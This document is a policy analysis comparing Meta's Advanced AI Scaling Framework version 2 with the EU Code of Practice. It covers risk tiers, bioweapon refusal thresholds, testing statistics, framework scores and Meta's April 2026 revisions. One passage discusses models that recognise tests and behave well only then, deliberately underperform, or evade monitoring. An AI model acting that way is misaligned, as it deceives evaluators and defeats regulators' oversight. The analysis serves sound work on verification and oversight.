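Meta has signed no part of the Code, so the AI Office has to judge the company's own rules. The latest version appears to be version 2 of Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, dated 7 April 2026. Meta called the first version, from February 2025, the Frontier AI Framework. Comparing the public texts shows only what Meta has promised in public. The company may also have given the AI Office a longer confidential document, which could fill some of the gaps.

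### How Meta decides whether to release a model

Meta starts from outcomes it wants to prevent, such as people with little training obtaining known biological weapons. For each outcome it writes threat scenarios, which describe how someone could bring it about with a model's help. It then tests the model, typically without safeguards, and assigns one of three levels:

- Moderate or lower: the model could not "substantially contribute" to any scenario, so Meta may release it.
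- High: releasing the model could substantially contribute to a scenario. Meta releases it only if safeguards reduce the risk to moderate.
- Critical: continued development could itself contribute to a scenario, or release could "uniquely enable" one and Meta cannot mitigate the risk in the release it plans. Meta continues development only if catastrophic risks are "within acceptable levels".

For cybersecurity, Meta first gives the model simple hacking puzzles, with ten attempts at each. If the model solves at least 75% of the puzzles in any category, Meta provisionally rates it high and holds back its release until after harder tests, such as breaking into a network of several machines with standard defences. Otherwise, Meta rates the model moderate or lower and does no harder tests.

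This first test is more sensitive than it looks from the 75% figure. If all the puzzles were equally hard, a model that solved each one on only 13% of attempts would reach 75% (1 − 0.87¹⁰ ≈ 0.75). That sensitivity suits a screening test, because a false alarm only means that Meta does some further testing.

### The rule-by-rule test

The wording in quotation marks comes from the Code's Safety and Security chapter, by Samwald and colleagues, and from Meta.

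| Subject | The Code | Meta's framework | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risks covered | Cyber-attacks, loss of control, "harmful manipulation", and "chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear" risks | Cyber-attacks, loss of control, chemical and biological risks | Partly matched; manipulation, radiological and nuclear risks missing |
| Criteria for acceptable risk | "Measurable" tiers, applied with a safety margin | Three levels, with example test scores | Matched, except for an explicit safety margin |
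| Outside evaluation | "Adequately qualified independent external evaluators" test the model, with two exceptions | External experts take part "where appropriate" | Missing |
| Security of model weights | A goal that specifies which attackers the company must keep out, plus listed measures or justified alternatives | "Heightened access controls" and an unspecified baseline | Impossible to tell from public text |
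| Reports to the AI Office | A report on each model by the time it reaches the market, unredacted unless national security law requires otherwise | A public report on each major release, with redactions | Partly met by other means |
| Assignment of responsibility | Clear responsibilities "across all levels of the organisation" | Two named posts, an internal review function and the board | Met by other means, if the review is independent |
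| Incident reporting | First report within two to 15 days | Reports critical incidents "as appropriate" | Missing |

Meta's framework omits manipulation more clearly than any other risk in the Code. Meta includes a risk only if it is plausible, catastrophic, new, and either immediate or impossible to remedy. A model that slowly distorted voters' beliefs might not meet the last condition. Meta says its other safety processes handle gradual harms. Those processes may be substantial, since Meta runs some of the world's largest social networks, but the AI Office would have to see them.

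Meta says it leaves out nuclear weapons because attackers are limited more by materials than by expertise. That is a sensible reason to give in a gap analysis, but it is less convincing for radiological attacks, since hospitals and industry use radioactive sources that are much easier to obtain than weapons-grade uranium.

The Code requires outside evaluation unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe, or the signatory looked early for qualified evaluators and found none. Meta's framework lets the company decide whether to use outside evaluators. Meta may use them for every model, and the AI Office could ask for their reports, but Meta could stop using them without breaking its framework.

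Security is difficult to compare because a company has good reason not to publish its defences, but it could still name the attackers it expects to stop. The Code describes one such group, outsiders without state backing, as roughly ten experienced professionals with several months and up to €1 million. Meta mentions "internal and external threat actors" without describing their resources. At the critical level, it promises protection only as far as "technically feasible and commercially practicable", so cost can limit the protection of its most dangerous models.

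Meta's public reports cover much of what the Code requires companies to give the AI Office, including test results, safeguards and the reasons for release. They also inform outside researchers, whereas the Code requires a public summary only where necessary to assess or reduce risk. But the AI Office would not see the redacted material, and the Code also entitles it to at least five random samples of a model's inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. An official reading these samples can notice that a model failed a test because of a software fault, which a table of scores would not show.

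Meta's Chief AI Officer approves releases and supervises the Director of Alignment and Risk, who manages the assessments. The current officer, Alexandr Wang, also promotes the models. When Meta released Muse Wonder on 12 October 2026, he told Bloomberg that it matched ChatGPT and Claude on coding and on financial and legal work (Constantin, 2026, *Meta says its new Muse model has reached the AI frontier*). Meta can't rely on the Code's presumption for companies with an independent risk executive if its risk director answers to the executive in charge of the models. It would have to show that its internal review function and board can overrule the Chief AI Officer.

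The missing incident deadlines matter less than the other gaps, because the AI Act already obliges Meta to report serious incidents without undue delay.

Meta's framework and the Code also differ in scope, which the table does not show. Meta applies its framework to models trained with at least 10²⁶ operations, or to models trained with fewer that are particularly capable in a dangerous field. The EU's threshold is 10²⁵. A Meta model trained with 3 × 10²⁵ operations could therefore have duties under Article 55 and fall outside Meta's framework. If that model were no more capable than an older one, the Code would often reduce the work too, but only after Meta had justified the comparison.

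Meta refused to sign the Code but has evidently borrowed from it on updates, where its framework follows Measure 1.3 almost word for word. Meta will revise the framework when it has "reasonable grounds to believe" that the framework's adequacy or Meta's adherence to it "has been materially undermined", and otherwise at least every twelve months.

### What level of protection the Code secures

The outcome test compares Meta with a level of protection, but the Code lets each signatory set that level. In a statement on the Future of Life Institute's website, the experts who led the drafting say the chapter specifies "a way of complying". METR (2025) noted that there was no consensus on what counts as an "acceptable level" of risk.

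The Code also lets signatories express their estimates in words such as "moderate", so two companies could use the same word for risks that differ a hundredfold. The AI Office can challenge a company's reasons for its criteria, but it has no official figure to cite.

CSET points out that because companies define their risk tiers in advance under the Code, they can't adjust their risk tolerance just before deciding on a release. This makes careless decisions less likely, but a company that set a high tolerance from the start could still comply.

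As with foreign meat inspection, the fairest benchmark is the protection achieved in practice. The AI Office would have to decide whether to compare the company with the best signatory, the typical one or the weakest one it still considers compliant. A company outside the Code could reasonably object if the Office demanded more from it than from the weakest compliant signatory.

Meta, like other companies, could cite the Code's recital on more efficient methods with equal or superior outcomes to support a comparison. However, a recital helps to interpret commitments and does not create a right to approval. Meta would still have to supply the evidence, because this recital puts the burden of proof on the provider. The recital also doesn't explain how to measure the outcomes.

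### The outcome test on biological weapons

Meta's framework is more specific than the Code about one safeguard. The Code requires safeguards to be "sufficiently robust under adversarial pressure". Meta illustrates its criteria with minimum scores on BioTIER, a set of questions that includes information useful for making biological weapons. For a model above the moderate level, at least 80% of responses must be refusals or otherwise safe. That minimum falls to 40% under a typical range of attacks designed to defeat the safeguards.

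A model could thus answer one in five of the plain questions unsafely and still pass. The 40% figure could mean either that four in ten answers stay safe under each attack, or that four in ten questions stay safe whichever attack the tester tries. The second reading is much stricter. Under the first, someone who made three attempts would get an unsafe answer 94% of the time (1 − 0.4³) if each attempt had an independent 60% chance of success.

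The danger is probably lower than this suggests. Repeated attempts are not independent, since no attack works on some questions, and Meta may notice someone who keeps trying. An unsafe answer may also contain little that an attacker could use. Meta describes the scores as illustrative and says it may raise them for more capable models. Even so, 40% is a low score for a safeguard meant to reduce a high risk to a moderate one, and the AI Office should ask Meta to explain how such a safeguard achieves that reduction.

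The Code has no pass mark, so nobody can tell from it whether a typical signatory does better than Meta. The AI Office could find out by running the same questions and attacks on Meta's model and several signatories' models. It would need to keep some questions secret so that companies couldn't train on them. If Meta's model gave fewer useful answers than most of the others, its low published mark would matter much less.

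Meta's *Muse Spark Safety & Preparedness Report* concludes that the first Muse Spark model presented acceptable levels of residual risk as deployed in the Meta AI assistant. Meta applied its own criteria, so this conclusion shows that the model met them but not that they were strict enough.

The answer could also change with how Meta releases the model. Constantin reports that Meta had not said whether it would publish Muse Wonder's weights. Publishing them could exempt Meta from some documentation duties under Article 53, but that exemption does not cover models with systemic risk. Publication also affects safety, because anyone who downloads the weights can retrain the model to stop refusing. Meta says it considers such attackers before an open release. A comparison based on refusals by a model on Meta's own servers would not apply to a downloadable copy.

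### How many tests a regulator would need

Suppose the AI Office sends a model 300 dangerous requests and the model refuses them all. If the true failure rate is *p* and the trials are independent, the chance of this result is (1 − *p*)³⁰⁰. When *p* is 1%, that chance is about 5%, so the test supports a failure rate below about 1% with 95% confidence. It doesn't show that the rate is zero, because a model that fails on average once in 200 requests would still pass all 300 trials about 22% of the time.

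| Failure rate to rule out | Trials needed if none fails | Trials needed if one fails |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | About 300 | About 470 |
| 0.1% | About 3,000 | About 4,700 |
| 0.01% | About 30,000 | About 47,000 |
| One in a million | About 3 million | About 4.7 million |

Even if a model gave harmful answers to only 0.1% of dangerous requests, a million such requests would produce a thousand harmful answers. A computer can send 3,000 requests in an afternoon, but someone has to judge whether each doubtful answer would really help an attacker. Studies that measure how much a model helps people in a laboratory cost far more per trial, so they rarely have enough participants to detect small effects.

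Comparing two models takes more work than testing one. If a signatory's model fails on 1% of requests and Meta's on 2%, the AI Office would need about 2,300 trials on each to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. With 300 trials on each, it would expect about three failures from the signatory's model and six from Meta's, a difference that could easily be due to chance. So a finding of "no significant difference" from a small test is poor evidence of equivalence.

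These figures assume independent trials. If the 300 requests are 30 questions, each worded ten ways, and the model treats all versions of a question alike, the Office has only 30 independent trials. Seeing no failures then supports a failure rate below about 9.5%. Attackers search for whatever the testers missed, so they may find weaknesses more often than a random sample of requests would.

A model may also behave differently when it recognises a test, a possibility Meta includes in its threat scenarios for loss of control. Suppose a model recognises nine tests out of ten and always behaves well in those. Only 300 of 3,000 trials then reveal how it behaves in ordinary use, and the testers would not know which 300. A clean result again supports only the claim that the rate of bad behaviour is below about 1%. If the model recognised every test, running more trials would not help.

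Companies can reduce this problem by making tests more realistic and by examining a model's reasoning and internal activity. The Code requires signatories to minimise the risk that a model deceives its evaluators, for example by deliberately performing badly. In the later stage of testing, Meta usefully treats a model as a concern unless the company can rule out with "reasonable confidence" that the model can evade monitoring.

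The risk of a catastrophe is even harder to measure, because there are no past cases to learn from. A refusal test doesn't show how many people will attempt an attack, whether they could obtain the materials, or whether they would have succeeded without the model. Even if the AI Office knows how often two models' safeguards fail, it can't calculate how much the difference in failure rates would change the chance of a catastrophe.

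### Whether signatories would pass the same test

The research group SaferAI has made the most detailed comparison of the companies' texts. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scores 12 frameworks on 65 criteria drawn from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria cover four equally weighted areas: how companies identify risks, analyse them, reduce them and govern the process. Firm commitments score higher than vague ones.

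| Company | Overall score | Score for governance | Signed the Code's safety chapter? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% | 49% | Yes |
| OpenAI | 33% | 35% | Yes |
| G42 | 24% | 38% | No |
| Meta | 21% | 15% | No |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | 12% | Yes |
| Microsoft | 18% | 25% | Yes |
| Amazon | 18% | 21% | Yes |
| xAI | 16% | 16% | Yes |
| NVIDIA | 16% | 23% | No |

Magic, Naver and Cohere scored between 8% and 11%, and the median of all twelve was 18%. The researchers disclose that SaferAI had helped G42 write its framework.

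The older version of Meta's framework outscored those of four of the six signatories in the table. If the AI Office rejected Meta's text simply for being vague, it would have trouble explaining why it accepted some of the others. Stelling and colleagues found that most companies use phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" for important decisions, including pausing development, so outsiders can't predict what a company will do or check afterwards whether it kept its word. Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would tolerate.

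Several signatories' public frameworks would also fail individual rows of the comparison with the Code. Only Anthropic described a dedicated executive risk officer in detail. Microsoft mentioned a related role, but OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Amazon and xAI did not. Google DeepMind was the only one of the twelve companies to cover all four risk areas the researchers suggested, including manipulation.

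These scores do not show that the signatories are breaking the Code. Signatories have to give the AI Office an unredacted framework, which may contain more than the public one. Anthropic also published a separate "Frontier Compliance Framework" in December 2025, but the researchers scored its older Responsible Scaling Policy because they considered it more comprehensive. They designed their criteria as an ideal and did not align them with the Code.

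The study measures what companies have written, so better drafting can raise a score. If Meta's governance text had scored 75%, which is what combining the best provisions found at any company would earn, its overall score would have risen from 21% to 36%, putting it first without any change to its models. The researchers acknowledge that they check whether a commitment is present, not whether the process behind it works.

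The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) grades companies' safety practices more broadly, including their research. Meta rose from sixth place to fourth. Mistral, which signed the whole Code, came last, and xAI, which signed the safety chapter, also received a failing grade. The graders did not test compliance with the Code, but their results are another reason not to treat a signature as proof of better protection.

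### What Meta changed in April 2026

Under Meta's first framework, the company had to "stop" development of a model at the critical risk level. Version 2 replaced this with "Develop with Mitigations". At the high risk level, "Do not release" became "Deploy with mitigations". Meta records both changes in a log at the end of the document.

Meta's *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI* (2026) announced the new version of the framework as "significantly updated and more rigorous", which is true of several parts. Center for AI Policy's *Meta's Frontier AI Framework* had objected that the first version covered only deliberate misuse and that the phrase "uniquely enable" set a narrow threshold. Version 2 adds loss of control and mostly uses "substantially contribute" instead, which should bring more models above the threshold. It also names the people responsible and commits Meta to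 publishing reports.

So more models now trigger precautions, but the strongest precaution has become less definite. How much protection was lost depends on how Meta would have applied the old rule, since a company that stops development can resume once it finds a safeguard. Under the new rule, Meta rated Muse Spark 1.1 high before mitigations and released it with mitigations in place, according to its *Muse Spark 1.1 Evaluation Report*.

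A gap analysis against the Code would not flag Meta's change from "stop" to "Develop with Mitigations", because the new wording is closer to the Code. Measure 4.2 also lets signatories proceed once they have reduced a risk to an acceptable level. Meta's earlier promise to stop went beyond that. If the AI Office had accepted the first version partly because of that promise, it would have to compare the two versions to notice that Meta had dropped it.

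Signatories rewrite their frameworks too. Stelling and colleagues report that xAI's draft contained specific capability thresholds, which the company removed from the final version in August 2025. Grok 4, which xAI had released the month before, exceeded the draft's thresholds on cybersecurity tests. The timing looks bad, but it doesn't prove that xAI removed the thresholds because Grok 4 had exceeded them. Meta's log at least lets outsiders see what changed.

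### What the AI Office could verify

The main weakness of any comparison between documents is that it relies on what providers declare about themselves, which the open letter of 2026 urged the EU to verify. Stelling and colleagues similarly argue that without independent audits, outsiders cannot distinguish a careful company with a thin framework from a careless one with a detailed framework. The AI Office now has legal powers to demand documents and access to models, so it could check much of Meta's case.

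| Question | How the AI Office could check | What would remain uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Did Meta follow its own procedure? | Compare dated records of decisions with the framework | Pressure on staff that nobody wrote down |
| Are the published test results right? | Repeat some tests with new questions, with and without safeguards | How the model behaves when it does not suspect a test |
| Could someone steal the weights? | Hire experts to attempt it with the budget in the Code | Attacks by states or by trusted employees |
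| Would Meta hold back a dangerous model? | Look for past releases that it delayed or cancelled | What it would do if a delay cost much more |

Some of this is easier for signatories because they have agreed to record their key decisions and to keep detailed descriptions of their evaluations and safeguards for at least ten years after a model's release. Meta's framework makes no such commitment, and requesting records will achieve little if nobody kept them. The AI Office should therefore tell non-signatories early which records it will want.

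Time is also a constraint. The Code suggests that evaluators need at least 20 business days for most risks and methods. One team testing for the four named risks in turn would need 80 business days, or about 16 weeks. Between April and October 2026, Meta released the first Muse Spark, versions 1.1 and 1.3, and Muse Wonder. Several teams could work at once, but the AI Office has more than 20 signatories to supervise. It will probably have to repeat a sample of each company's tests, choosing the sample itself so that the company can't prepare only the parts it expects officials to examine.

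### Whether strict matching would freeze immature methods

Meta calls evaluating AI models a "nascent science" and says it has no fixed set of tests for every model. If the AI Office insisted on the tests that signatories use today, companies might keep running them after they had stopped being informative. For example, a hacking test that every new model passes can no longer separate a dangerous model from a harmless one. A company with a better test would also have to run the old one, or spend months explaining why it had not.

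The Code calls for evaluations that are at least state of the art but doesn't prescribe particular tests, and its definition of "appropriate" includes innovative methods that go beyond the state of the art. A strict rule-by-rule test of Meta's framework could therefore give Meta less flexibility than the Code gives its signatories.

But the argument applies to only some of the gaps. Meta doesn't need a scientific breakthrough to promise a first incident report within five days of a serious cybersecurity breach, or to let outside evaluators test each major model. Stelling and colleagues' results support this distinction. Combining the best provisions from all twelve frameworks would score 75% for governance, but only 39% for analysing and evaluating risk. Companies already know how to assign responsibility and arrange audits, but most have not put these practices in writing.

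The AI Office could let Meta replace an old testing method with a new one once the company had run both for a while, as a bank supervisor can require for a new risk model.

Of the gaps in Meta's framework, manipulation is the most excusable, because researchers have no settled way to measure how far a model could distort a whole population's beliefs. The Code accepts a qualitative estimate in such cases, so Meta could describe how its models might be used for mass manipulation, how serious it thinks the risk is and what it does about it, and improve the measurements later.
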